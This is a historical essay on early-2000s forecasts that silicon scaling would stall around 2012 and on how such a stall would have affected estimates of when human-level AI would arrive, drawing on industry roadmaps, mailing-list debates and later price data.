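One remedy for tunnelling is an insulator made of a different material, which can be thicker and still let the gate control the current. The roadmap's experts thought low-power chips would need one by about 2005. Intel's announcement of November 2001 excited Bradbury partly because it included such an insulator. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute replied that Intel was mostly catching up with its competitors and that the design would not reach production before 2005. He was right to be cautious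 about the date, but he seems to have confused two kinds of insulator. The "low-k" materials he said other companies were already using go between a chip's wires and don't reduce leakage through the gate.

Heat was a more immediate problem. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy in proportion to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. In an ideal shrink, capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 times their old values, and the clock runs 1.4 times faster. Power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half what it was. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so each square centimetre gives off the same heat as before.

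In reality, Allan and colleagues reported, voltage fell only to 0.85 of its previous value with each generation, while clock speed doubled. Power per transistor therefore stayed almost the same (0.7 × 0.85² × 2 ≈ 1), and each square centimetre gave off twice as much heat. Lowering the voltage faster would have helped, but it would also have increased leakage.

Pat Gelsinger, who headed processor design at Intel, warned chip engineers in a February 2001 talk that if designers did not change course, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and the heat of the sun's surface five years later. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) quoted him as doubting that anyone knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip. According to IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*, he had told journalists before the talk that until then the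 only limit had been the ability to manufacture chips at a reasonable cost.

Some server chips were already close to the limit. Collins (2003) described an Intel Itanium that would give off 130 watts from 310 square millimetres, or 42 watts per square centimetre. Allan and colleagues expected affordable air cooling to remove only 50 watts per square centimetre by 2016. They estimated that by then, processors designed in the existing way would produce more than 25 times as much heat as their packaging could handle.

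Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, expected transistor counts to keep doubling under Moore's Law for at least another decade, but wanted designers to use the transistors differently. One proposal was to put several processors on each chip. He cited a rule of thumb that a new processor design with twice the area of the old one is only about 1.4 times as fast. Two of the old processors can do nearly twice the work of one if the work divides well.

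Clock speeds did later stop rising, but forecasters like Eder were already counting on clusters of many processors, so a limit on clock speed was less serious for them than a limit on the number of transistors per dollar. Heat could still raise the price of computing in the long run. Solomon expected that future chips might have room for hundreds of processors, many of which would have to stand idle to save power even though they cost as much to make as the ones in use.

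Tiny transistors are also hard to make alike. The roadmap's experts assumed that manufacturers could keep gate length within 10% of its target. For a 9-nanometre gate, that margin is 0.9 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. Manufacturers print gates with a light-sensitive coating, and the required precision was approaching the size of the molecules in it. Solomon noted a similar problem in transistors built on very thin films of silicon, where slight variations in thickness greatly change electrical behaviour. Individual transistors may still work, but fewer chips contain millions that all work as intended, so each good chip costs more.

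### The rising price of a factory

Four hours after Finney's post, Huck (2002) suggested in *What driving --Moore's Law to hit the wall in 10 years* that chipmakers would reach financial limits before physical ones. He wrote that as features shrink, fabrication plants become more expensive and companies build fewer of them. He thought diminishing returns on capital might slow progress more than the size of the smallest working transistor would.

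Huck gave no figures, but Fixmer (2002), in *Internet Insight*, an eWeek article from that April, cited Moore's 1995 observation that the cost of chipmaking doubles every three years. Gelsinger put the price of a modern plant at well over $2 billion. If that price doubled every three years from 2001, a plant would cost $16 billion in 2010 and $32 billion in 2013, nearly as much as Intel's sales in its record year of 2000. Fixmer thought these costs could exceed the resources of even the largest chipmakers by the middle of that decade.

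An expensive plant is worth building if it makes enough transistors. Suppose every plant processes the same area of silicon, and the cost of a new plant doubles every three years. If chipmakers introduce a new feature size every three years, the number of transistors a new plant makes also doubles in that time, so the plant cost per transistor stops falling. If they introduce one every two years, the plant cost per transistor halves every six years. Larger wafers and bigger plants lower this cost by spreading it over more silicon, but chipmakers then have to sell more chips.

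The ITRS estimated that the chip market grew by an average of about 17% a year. A plant price that doubles every three years grows by about 26% a year. At those rates, over 15 years the market would grow about tenfold and the price of a plant 32-fold, so the same share of the industry's sales would pay for only a third as many plants. Companies can adapt for a while by merging or sharing plants, so Huck's argument implied that the number of chipmakers would fall well before the doubling stalled.

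The roadmap raised the same worry, stating that most people in the industry found it difficult to imagine affording another 15 years of such increases. Its forecast for the cost of a transistor assumes that the industry would solve the problem somehow. In the table, that cost halves every two years, but the number of transistors on a chip of constant size doubles only every three. For both forecasts to hold, the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon would have to fall by three quarters or more by 2016, although Moore said it had been roughly constant throughout his career. The transistor cost figures, which were the most important in the roadmap for anyone estimating when human-level AI would arrive from price-performance, are therefore better read as a target than as a prediction.

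### Buyers who had enough speed

Moore's original argument was about manufacturing costs and assumed that somebody would buy the chips. Tuomi said it implied an economy in which "demand is infinite". That assumption looked less safe after the slump of 2001. In February 2002, Burggraaf was looking for an application that could revive the industry, and suggested home broadband (*Key conference has major message*). Bradbury had noticed in December 2000 that Intel was promoting voice and face recognition, and concluded that the company was having "a very hard time finding uses for the speed".

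Readers of Slashdot, the website where Finney found the EE Times article, disagreed about whether computers needed to get faster. In the discussion of Elledan's post, *The End Of The Innovation Road for CMOS*, one reader complained that processors had become ten times faster in five years without making computers feel much faster, and proposed a five-year freeze so that programmers would have to write better code. Another, replying to a similar comment, wrote that AI, robots and driverless cars would need far more computing power. A third predicted that without faster chips nobody would have a reason to replace a computer, and the hardware industry would collapse.

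Huck thought the largest growing market was in developing countries, where people needed cheap computing more than fast computing, and he imagined a $25 solar-powered mobile phone. Such a market would have mixed effects on Moore's Law. Sellers of cheap phones might still want smaller transistors, which make simple chips cheaper as well as complicated chips faster. But a chipmaker can also produce simple chips cheaply in an old plant it has already paid for, which does nothing to finance a new one.

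Human-level AI would have created enormous demand for computing (Eder valued a machine that could do an engineer's job at $3 million), but only once it existed or was clearly close. Until then, people buying computers for offices, homes and websites had to pay for each new generation of chips. A stall caused by weak demand would have been easier to reverse than one caused by a physical limit, because spending could recover when somebody found a new use for fast chips.

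### Could another technology take over?

Finney's main reason for doubt was how long it would take to replace silicon. He listed carbon nanotubes, molecules based on benzene, and three-dimensional silicon chips as possible successors. To keep Moore's Law going, chipmakers would have to convert factories worldwide to one of them within ten years, and reach commercial levels of quality and reliability.

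Leitl replied to Finney that molecular circuits would not need such factories. The molecules would assemble themselves, perhaps as a coating on an ordinary silicon chip, and making them would be "just synthetic organic chemistry". He expected molecular memories by 2012 and molecular logic soon afterwards. If he was right, this dealt with Huck's point as well. Bradbury added that the company CALMEC already had molecular memories, in which a molecule stored data by flipping to its mirror image. But he admitted that storing and reading each signal took a relatively large number of molecules, and that the size of the lasers was probably the limit, as it was for DVDs. A memory with that limit would not have been much of an advance.

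Yudkowsky thought that progress until 2012 would probably be enough. Mike Lorrey replied that the 2012 limit applied only to silicon and copper. He wrote that gallium arsenide and gold would give chips another boost, and that a switch to chips that used light would begin around 2005. The evidence was against him on gallium arsenide. Solomon recalled that engineers had rapidly developed it and similar materials in the 1980s to compete with silicon in fast switching, but that these materials had found only specialised uses. The competition had mainly pushed silicon to improve faster. The roadmap's six candidates for future logic do not include chips that compute with light.

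The Semiconductor Industry Association chapter lists molecular memory as available some time after 2010, so Leitl's date for memories was possible. According to the chapter, logic would be harder, because a new device would have to go at least 100 times beyond what CMOS could do and would need gain, the ability to restore a signal that has weakened in a circuit. Most molecular devices of the time had only two terminals, whereas a transistor has a third, where a small signal can control a larger current between the other two.

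Nanotubes, sheets of carbon atoms rolled into cylinders a few nanometres wide, were further along. Researchers had already made working transistors from them, and in 2001 a group built an inverter, one of the simplest logic circuits, from two transistors on a single tube. But the way a sheet rolls up determines whether the tube behaves like a metal or a semiconductor, and nobody had a practical way to build complex circuits from nanotubes.

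Stacking layers of silicon was a smaller step. The roadmap cites estimates that it would cut the delay in a chip's wiring by 60%, but also lists heat removal, testing and a lack of design software as obstacles. Stacking could also keep Moore's Law going without making computing any cheaper, which matters for an AI forecast. A second layer doubles the number of transistors on a chip, but if it costs as much to make as the first, each transistor costs the same as before.

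### Schön's molecular transistors

In the autumn of 2001, molecular logic seemed to have made a major advance. In October, Jan Hendrik Schön and his colleagues at Bell Labs reported in *Nature* that they had made a transistor from a single layer of molecules. In November, they reported in *Science* that they had made one from a single molecule. *Physics World* wrote that electronics on this scale was moving "out of the realm of science fiction".

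Fixmer's article of April 2002 described the excitement over "new life for Moore's Law" and pointed out that assembling transistors by chemistry could also avoid the rising cost of factories. Fixmer wrote that, if all went well, chips could become about a million times denser within 15 years, enough to support something approaching human intelligence. Density would have to double every nine months, twice as fast as in the usual version of Moore's Law.

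On 23 May, four days after Finney's post, Physics World's *Molecular electronics claims called into question* (2002) reported that the final graphs in the two papers looked very similar. Paul McEuen, a Cornell physicist, had found a similar graph, with the scale changed by a factor of five, in an earlier paper by the same group. Bell Labs appointed a committee to investigate.

In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) found that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations they examined. He had used the same data to represent different devices and had replaced measurements with mathematical functions. With minor exceptions, he had made and measured the devices alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most important results. He had deleted almost all the raw data, and no working device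 remained. The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct.

Bell Labs fired Schön on 25 September (Durrani, *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*, 2002). On 1 November his co-authors retracted eight papers from *Science* (Semiconductor Digest, *Authors retract Science papers based on Schon's work*, 2002). Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct* reported that managers had known of problems with his work since the autumn of 2001 but had put them down to sloppiness.

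The devices chapter of the industry's roadmap describes the three-terminal molecular transistor as "recently demonstrated" and cites Schön's fraudulent *Science* paper. The only other reference for such a device is a theoretical study, so without Schön the roadmap had no experimental evidence that a single molecule could act as a transistor. The work on nanotubes and two-terminal molecular devices did not depend on him, so molecular electronics was still possible, but the case for having it in factories by 2012 was much weaker. Finney had called that date a long shot before the scandal broke.

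### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

Kurzweil agreed with Finney about silicon. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he expected the main parts of a transistor to be a few atoms wide within about twelve years, after which they could shrink no further. But he did not think this would stop the growth of computing power. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology to sustain that growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors replaced them. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth technology, and he preferred to make them from carbon nanotubes. By his estimate, a cubic inch of nanotube circuits would have the computing power of a million human brains.

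His history shows that growth can continue after one technology reaches its limits. It is weaker as a forecast, because it contains only four changes of technology, and one success doesn't guarantee that the next technology will arrive on time. The transistor also had a long head start, since its inventors had it working in 1947, several years before companies began selling vacuum-tube computers. According to the ITRS, the research behind the modern silicon transistor began in the 1940s, but the industry as people knew it in 2001 did not start until the late 1960s. Researchers built the first nanotube transistors around 1998. With a similar delay of 20 years or more, nanotube chips would have arrived in about 2018 at the earliest, well after Finney's deadline.

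Progress can slow even during a successful change of technology. In Nordhaus's draft figures, price-performance took 44 months to double in the 1960s, when integrated circuits came into use. On Eder's high estimate for the brain, a slow decade like that would have delayed AI by years even if Kurzweil was right about the long run.

Finney and Kurzweil paid little attention to how much engineers could still improve transistors without replacing silicon. Stretching silicon slightly lets charge move through it more easily. IEEE Spectrum's *The Amazing Vanishing Transistor Act* reported that IBM had measured gains of 60% and that Intel was already using the technique at a plant in Oregon. Solomon estimated that using new insulators and placing gates on both sides of a thin layer of silicon might nearly halve the shortest usable gate. By Finney's arithmetic, that reduction equals almost two shrinks,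 or about four years.

Chipmakers could also fit more transistors on a chip without shortening the gates. Solomon noted in 2002 that gate lengths in some memory chips had effectively stopped shrinking while the chips kept getting denser. Something similar later happened with processors. Phone chips of the 14- and 16-nanometre generations came out after Finney's deadline, but SemiWiki put their gates at about 34 nanometres, roughly the length he had expected in 2005 or 2006. A later roadmap showed gate lengths levelling off in 2021. SemiWiki gave an explanation close to Huck's, that engineers could make gates shorter than 10 nanometres but the cost made it doubtful that they should.

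## How long a stall would have delayed human-level AI

A stall around 2012, whatever its cause, would have kept computing from getting cheaper. Whether it would also have delayed human-level AI depends on four premises:

1. Human-level AI needs a certain amount of computing.
2. That amount was not yet affordable in 2002.
3. Only cheaper chips could make it affordable.
4. The software would be ready when the hardware was.

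If all four are true, each year of a stall delays human-level AI by a year. If enough computing was already affordable, a stall causes no delay. If buyers can make up for expensive chips by spending more, or if the software would have been late anyway, the delay is shorter than the stall.

### How much computing was needed

Human-level AI must require some minimum amount of computing power, since even a perfect program would be useless on a pocket calculator. A stall delays human-level AI only if that minimum is more than people can afford when growth stops. In Eder's model, this means more than 640 TFlops, which $3 million would have bought at the start of 2012.

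AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates of the computing needed to reproduce what a brain does, ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 operations a second. That range spans 53 doublings, or 80 years of progress at 18 months each. If the lowest estimate is right, one TFlop is enough. Eder put the cost of that at $397,000 in March 2002, so a stall would not have delayed human-level AI. Some of the higher estimates are for copying a brain in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 for this, depending on how much detail the copy needs. Eder's figures imply a price of $4,700 per TFlop in 2012, so the smallest of these machines would have cost $4.7 billion that year and the next $47 trillion.

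Later writers still disagree about the low end. A LessWrong post, *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, treats 10^14 operations a second as a very conservative upper limit and notes that a single gaming graphics card does nearly that many. A reader objected that the card reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, whereas brain signals are sparse. In 2001, Leitl had made a similar point about memory.

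### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 1998

In September 1998, during an argument on the Extropians list about how fast the Singularity would come, Yudkowsky denied that anyone had to wait for better computers. He thought that with a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project and as much computing power as a human brain, he could have an AI of superhuman scientific ability running within five years. With much less computing power it would probably take ten years, and "a substantial fraction of the current Internet" would be enough. He concluded that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996".

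On these figures, there was no point in waiting for better hardware. Bostrom expected a supercomputer to reach the low estimate of the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008. A team that waited for it and then worked for five years would finish between 2009 and 2013. A team that started at once on the existing Internet would finish in 2008, even if hardware progress stalled.

The basis for the five- and ten-year figures is unclear. In *Singularity*, an email to the list that month, Hanson wrote that he had skimmed many of Yudkowsky's web pages and found only one, the essay *Staring into the Singularity*, that came close to an analysis of times and speeds. Yudkowsky answered that the passage Hanson had picked out illustrated explosive growth and was not a technical argument for it. Hanson replied that it was still "by far the most technical argument" about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's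 site, and asked to see anything better. He then asked whether anyone else on the list found Yudkowsky's case a "persuasive technical analysis".

Yudkowsky answered that anyone who wanted the equations of economic forecasting was "simply out of luck", because such equations had never predicted the course of the human race. He could have drawn a graph from past trends in computing power and the runs of EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules, but he thought it would be "a statistical lie". In the same exchange, he called the argument from Moore's Law, the other side's favourite evidence, "specious" for anyone but a computing researcher.

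Yudkowsky's refusal to invent precise curves was reasonable, but "five years" and "ten years" were still numerical estimates, and Hanson was entitled to ask for their basis. A useful answer would have said how much computing the planned program would use and why, which didn't require elaborate equations. Yudkowsky offered only confidence in his own ability. Nobody gave him a Manhattan Project, so the forecast was never tested, and it is too weak to show that the world already had enough hardware in 1998.

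### Hixson's cluster

On 16 August 2001, *The Dazzle Effect* (Hixson, 2001) took up the same question and included price estimates. Hixson recalled from a Singularity Institute document that a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, would need at least 32 processors running at 2 gigahertz. Computers with eight processors were available, faster cables for linking machines were due that autumn, and Beowulf clusters were becoming common. Hixson expected a system twice as powerful as the minimum to cost about $10,000 by the end of the year, and a rack of 64 linked computers to cost less than $20,000 early in 2002. Hixson therefore expected that any reasonably profitable business could afford enough computing power for AI by the middle of 2002.

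These prices were too low. A rack of 64 computers for $20,000 works out to about $310 each, but Intel's 2 gigahertz Pentium 4, released later that month, cost $562 for the processor alone. Eder's figures from the following March suggest about $710 for a complete machine with a slower chip, or about $45,000 for 64 of them. A profitable business could have paid that too, so the error doesn't change Hixson's conclusion.

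The figure of 32 processors was a bigger problem. Yudkowsky replied within five hours that he had "pulled [it] out of thin air" as an example, and had chosen it so that people could build the system with current technology. The figure described an AI still under development. By Eder's method of counting operations per tick, 32 such processors provide about 0.09 TFlops, roughly a thousandth of Eder's low estimate for a brain. Closing that gap would take ten doublings, or 15 years.

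Yudkowsky went further than Hixson, saying that any profitable business could already buy enough hardware to start developing AI "if they knew what they were doing", and that this had probably been true since 1995. To build AI without that knowledge, he said, a company would probably need "substantially more hardware than exists in the human mind".

In 2001 Yudkowsky claimed only that existing computers were enough to begin work on human-level AI, whereas in 1998 he had said they were enough to finish it. A company that began in 1995 could still run short of computing power later, and a stall would then delay it. Yudkowsky remarked that if hardware equal to a human were as cheap as Hixson's cluster, "we probably really would have AI by now, software problem or no." He evidently thought that such hardware still cost more than that, and that its price affected when AI would arrive.

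### Buying more chips instead of cheaper ones

In a May 2002 reply to Finney, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if chips stopped improving. He thought that growth until 2012 should be "more than enough". If it was not, and nothing replaced silicon, he expected manufacturers to put more processors on each chip, build chips in three dimensions and fit more chips into each box. He thought these steps would sustain progress until 2030, and he would be "*really* surprised" if anyone needed more.

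The 18 years from 2012 to 2030 include 12 doublings, which multiply computing power by about 4,100. Adding chips to a computer can provide that much computing power but can't make it cheaper. If a chip costs the same in 2030 as in 2012, a computer with 4,100 times as many chips as a $10,000 computer costs about $41 million.

Putting more processors on a chip lowers the price of computing, up to a point. By the rule of thumb that Gelsinger cited, a processor with four times the area is only twice as fast. A designer could replace one large processor with 16 small ones in the same total area. Each would run at a quarter of the speed, so the chip would do four times as much work if the work divided perfectly among them. That gain equals two doublings, or three years of progress. With 256 processors, it would be four doublings, or six years. After that, the processors would be too small to divide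 further, and the rest of the growth to 2030 would have to come from bigger budgets.

If prices froze completely, a buyer who raised spending from $10,000 to $10 billion would still get a million times as much computing. That is 20 doublings, or 30 years of progress at 18 months per doubling. Ten billion dollars was a large sum in 2001, but it was only a third more than Intel's planned capital spending for that year.

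The same reasoning gives a price for the machines in Eder's forecast. The middle column of this table assumes that computing stayed at Eder's price of January 2003, about $300,000 per TFlop, and the last column assumes that it stopped getting cheaper at the start of 2012:

| Estimate of the computing needed | Cost if prices freeze in January 2003 | Cost if prices freeze in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 TFlops (Moravec; Eder, low) | $30 million | $470,000 |
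| 1,000 TFlops (Carlsmith) | $300 million | $4.7 million |
| 20,000 TFlops (Kurzweil) | $6 billion | $94 million |
| 100,000 TFlops (Bostrom and Eder, high) | $30 billion | $470 million |

Eder's forecast of "never" applied only to a machine that had to be cheaper than an engineer. A government that didn't need the machine to save money could have bought one for $470 million, about five times the price of the $94 million supercomputer that Bostrom mentioned. A stall would therefore have been a much greater obstacle to replacing engineers than to building the first human-level AI.

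Higher spending would usually make up for less than 30 years of lost progress, however, because few serious AI projects start with $10,000. Going from Eder's $3 million to $10 billion gives fewer than 12 doublings, or about 17 and a half years, and a government that already spends $94 million could make up for only ten years. Nobody could repeat the increase, either, since another ten doublings at frozen prices would cost $10 trillion, about what the American economy produced in a year.

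People can spend more whether or not chips are improving. A buyer willing to pay $470 million could have had the machine in 2012 with or without a stall, but one willing to pay $47 million would have had it five years later with normal progress and never with a stall. Bigger budgets shorten the delay from a stall only if they make the machine affordable before the stall starts, or if people spend more because of the stall.

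At January 2003 prices, $10 billion would have bought about 33,000 TFlops, or nearly 19 million processors. If each computer drew 100 watts, all of them would have used almost 2 gigawatts in total, the output of two large power stations. An order that large would probably have raised chip prices.

A million processors are also hard to use together. If one ten-thousandth of a job has to run step by step on a single processor, a million processors can finish the job at most 10,000 times faster. That speedup equals 20 years of progress, instead of the 30 that a millionfold speedup would equal. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Hixson suggested spreading an AI's less urgent work over the Internet, as the SETI project did in its search for alien signals. He expected this to let the AI solve harder problems but slow it down drastically.

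*One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier 2000) described two further obstacles. The first is that doubling the size of a problem usually makes it take much more than twice as long to solve. If the time grows with the square of the problem's size, a million times the computing power can handle a problem only a thousand times larger, whether that power comes from faster chips or more of them. The second, which Lanier called "messy" scaling, is that different parts of a system grow at different rates, so one of them holds up the rest. Messy scaling is worse for a buyer who adds processors, because each added processor has to exchange data with the others.

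A single enormous machine also allows fewer experiments than many small ones, as Moravec told Hanson in 1998. And someone has to be confident enough in the software to risk $10 billion on it.

### Lanier's case that software was the bottleneck

Lanier's main complaint was that people did not write much better programs as their machines got faster, which he called the "Great Shame of computer science." He accepted that a given sum bought twice as much speed every year and a half, and that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years.

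Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Ten years earlier, indexing had taken about an hour. On his new laptop, which was far faster and had far more storage, it took all night, because the disk's capacity had grown more than the speed of the connection between the disk and the processor. He also blamed old code that programmers could not safely change, and schedules so rushed that nobody had time to make later work easier. Moore's Law made the rush worse, because companies kept revising their programs to take advantage of new chips. He saw no evidence that hardware was improving fast enough to overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

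If Lanier was right, the hardware for human-level AI would be ready long before anyone knew how to write the software, so a hardware stall shorter than that gap would not delay it. A pause might even help if it relieved the pressure on programmers, which is what the Slashdot reader who wanted a five-year freeze in processor speeds hoped it would do.

A subscriber posted the essay to the Extropians list in September 2000 under the heading *Lanier's losing his edge?*, complained of several non sequiturs, and invited the others to criticize it. Kurzweil gave a fuller answer on Edge the next year. He attributed slow programs mainly to users' constant demands for more functions, and argued that if those demands stopped, faster chips would soon eliminate the delays. This is a fair reply to the laptop example, since the new machine had many more files to index.

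Kurzweil agreed that software improved more slowly than hardware. On Edge he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. He cited his own companies, where three or four people now did in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. That is a gain of ten- to fifteenfold or more, or one doubling about every seven years, which roughly supports his estimate.

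Kurzweil's example of speech recognition improved much faster than the six-year doubling time he gave for programming. In 1985 a program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000, and in 2001 one with 100,000 words cost $50. Words per dollar grew ten-thousandfold in 16 years, doubling every 14 months. The measure is crude, because a program also gets cheaper when more people buy it, but 14 months is also the doubling time that Nordhaus found for hardware. Lanier's examples were mostly programs that people wrote by hand. Speech recognition relied on methods such as neural networks, in which a program adjusts itself to examples, and more computing lets it learn from more of them. Human-level AI could plausibly depend on such methods, so Lanier's laptop example is a poor guide to its progress.

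Even so, Kurzweil expected the software to be ready later than the hardware. He thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's regions within 30 years, by 2031. On his curve, $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in about 2023. If the models took until 2031, a stall of up to eight years would not have delayed AI, as long as the research continued at the same speed.

A stall in hardware might also have delayed the software. Brain scanning, which Kurzweil said was doubling in speed and cost-effectiveness every year, needs a great deal of computing, and so do the self-adjusting programs he used in his own work. If cheap computing speeds up software research, as Moravec also assumed, a stall delays both, and the gap between when each would be ready does not absorb the delay. Lanier, in his *Postscript* on Kurzweil (2001), denied that fundamental intellectual achievement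 was inexorably speeding up, and on that view a stall would have slowed it less.

### A Moon made of computing material

In the reply to Hixson, Yudkowsky also imagined a case in which AI would depend almost entirely on hardware. Leitl had talked of a Moon made of "computronium", material that does nothing but compute, as efficiently as possible. Yudkowsky doubted that he or Leitl would need as much as a week to "wake it up".

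With enough computing power, programmers could create intelligent programs by simulated evolution, without understanding how to design them. A programmer would write a small program that copies itself with occasional errors, as in Tierra, an experiment in which such programs competed inside a computer. The copies that did best would multiply, and some of their descendants would become intelligent. Yudkowsky imagined a population of a trillion programs, each with as much computing power as millions of brains.

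That is at least 10^18 brains' worth of computing power, or 60 doublings more than a single brain. At 18 months per doubling, reaching it would take 90 years from the day one brain's worth became affordable. The example shows that hardware can substitute for knowledge, but only in enormous amounts.

Hixson was not sure that size alone would be enough. Hixson thought that a "big adding machine would probably stay an adding machine", and that even a vast computer would need somebody to aim it at roughly the right goal. Hixson accepted that evolution would work, but even then someone has to set up a competition that rewards intelligence. The objection therefore still counts against Yudkowsky's further suggestion that the Moon might wake up by itself, from random noise in its circuits. Lanier reported that more than ten years of work on evolving programs had produced some impressive isolated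 results but nothing that improved software in general.

Yudkowsky's company of 1995, which knows exactly what to do, and the Moon, whose programmers know almost nothing, are extremes, with many combinations of knowledge and computing between them. After a stall, people would have to wait until they knew enough to manage with the computing they could afford. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed every three years while chips double in price-performance every 18 months. The gap between the computing AI needs and what people can afford then halves every year, and a gap of ten doublings closes in ten years. If chips stop improving for good, better methods alone close the gap in 30 years, so the stall delays AI by 20 years.

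### The delay from a ten-year stall

A temporary stall is easier to put into numbers. On Eder's high estimate, $3 million would buy enough computing in 2023 if growth continued. Suppose instead that prices freeze from the start of 2012 to the start of 2022, after which the old rate of growth resumes. The amount of computing needed stays fixed, and human-level AI arrives when both the hardware and the software are ready:

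| Circumstances | Hardware affordable | Software ready | Delay to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software is ready by 2023 | 2033 | 2023 | 10 years |
| Same, but the freeze leads the buyer to spend ten times as much | 2028 | 2023 | 5 years |
| Software takes until 2031, whatever happens to chips | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years |
| Software would have taken until 2031, but research runs at half speed during the freeze | 2033 | 2036 | 5 years |

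A one-for-one delay appears only in the top row, where all four premises hold. In the bottom row, the software causes the delay, because five lost years of research push its completion past the date when the hardware becomes affordable. With Eder's low estimate, a freeze in 2012 would have come four years too late to affect the hardware.

### The Singularity Institute's forecasting tool

In the summer of 2008, a team at the Singularity Institute built *Uncertain Future*, a website where people could enter their beliefs about technology and see what date for human-level AI followed from them. This was closer to the analysis that Hanson had asked for ten years earlier. *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the developers' introduction to the site, divides the question into four parts: whether such an AI is possible, how long it would take if life went on as usual, how much a catastrophe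 would change the answer, and how much a way of boosting human intelligence would change it.

In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, a paper by members of the team, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) wrote that forecasters usually told one detailed story about the future and were too confident in it. The team therefore asked users for a range of probabilities on each point, including when Moore's Law would level off. Users who had no opinion could adopt an expert's, such as Gelsinger's 2008 view that the trend would continue through 2029 or Moore's 2005 view that a fundamental limit was 10 to 20 years away.

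The answer went into the estimate for "neuromorphic" AI, which The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as a software model of the human brain, detailed enough to reproduce general intelligence. The developers set out the calculation in *A5 Math*:

chance of neuromorphic AI by a given year = chance that AI is possible × chance of enough hardware by then × chance of enough knowledge by then

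Multiplying the last two chances is the probabilistic version of Bostrom's rule that AI arrives when the slower of hardware and software is finished. The best-funded project has enough hardware when

computing per dollar × money available > computing needed

The user gave a range for the money and for the computing needed, and both then stayed fixed for the whole period. Computing per dollar rose exponentially at first and then approached a ceiling. The user's date for the end of Moore's Law set that ceiling, and each extra 18 months of growth doubled it. (The developers defined Moore's Law as a doubling of transistor counts every two years but used it here for price-performance.)

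The developers suggested several possible budgets in *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI projects?* A project that funders mostly ignored might have $1 million or less for computers, and one like the existing Blue Brain simulation about $10 million. A wealthy enthusiast might provide $30 million. If governments backed AI as they had backed the Human Genome Project, $500 million might be available.

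The effect of the Moore's Law question is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a user thinks that a brain needs 10^17 operations a second, give or take a factor of ten. The user is also unsure of the budget by a factor of three and of the end of Moore's Law by five years. Starting from Eder's price of January 2003 and an 18-month doubling time, the chance that the project ever has enough hardware is:

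| Money for computers | Moore's Law levels off around 2015 | Moore's Law levels off around 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 8% | 69% |
| $10 million | 24% | 88% |
| $30 million | 35% | 93% |
| $500 million | 66% | 99% |

A project with $500 million and an early end to Moore's Law has about the same chance as one with $1 million and a late end. As in the frozen-price calculation, a budget 500 times larger is worth nine doublings, or a little over 13 years, and the early and late end dates are 14 years apart.

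For the final estimate, suppose the user also gives a 90% chance that AI is possible and an 80% chance that neuroscientists will know enough by 2070, when the model ends. With $30 million for computers, the chance of neuromorphic AI by then is about 25% if Moore's Law levels off around 2015 and 67% if it lasts until around 2029.

Two of the developers' simplifications bias these figures in opposite directions. The fixed budget exaggerates the effect of a stall, because nobody in the model can respond by spending more. But the model also treats progress in neuroscience as independent of computing, which understates the effect, because a stall never slows research. The developers acknowledged a related problem in their FAQ. If a working copy of the brain had to include every individual neuron, it would require both more computing and more knowledge, yet the model treats the two requirements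 as unrelated.

For human-level AI that did not copy the brain, users entered a range of dates. The model did not separately adjust these dates for hardware, so an early end to Moore's Law delayed this kind of AI only if users had taken it into account when choosing the dates.

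## What happened to computing prices after 2002

Processor clock speed, one of the trends called Moore's Law, had already leveled off by 2008, when the Singularity Institute's team asked people to guess when Moore's Law would do so. The clock speed of Intel's fastest processor rose from 1.7 to 2.8 gigahertz between April 2001 and August 2002, reached 3.8 gigahertz about two years later, and then stopped rising.

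### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Leakage eventually left designers little room to lower the voltage further, and without lower voltages each shrink made chips hotter. Suppose a shrink cuts capacitance to 0.7 times its old value while the voltage stays the same. With a clock 1.4 times faster, each transistor uses about as much power as before (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1). Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so that area gives off twice the heat. Even at the old clock speed, it gives off 40% more heat than before the shrink.

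*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2003 and 2004, when faster chips began to need expensive cooling. Intel had planned to sell a 4 gigahertz Pentium 4 by the end of 2004, but postponed the chip in August and abandoned it in October (*Intel stops the clock race*, Silicon Semiconductor). The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* reported that Intel would stay at 3.8 gigahertz, double the chip's cache and put more research into dual-core chips, which have two processors on one piece of silicon. The Financial Times article *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips* (London, 2004) described the decision as the end of a 30-year strategy.

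The Register still expected Intel to pass 4 gigahertz in 2006. Flamm noted in 2018 that Intel had only recently begun selling chips faster than that. The industry's 2001 roadmap had forecast 28.8 gigahertz for 2016, about seven times the actual speed. In January 2002 Broderick had passed on a news report that Intel's newest transistors should lead to 20-gigahertz chips.

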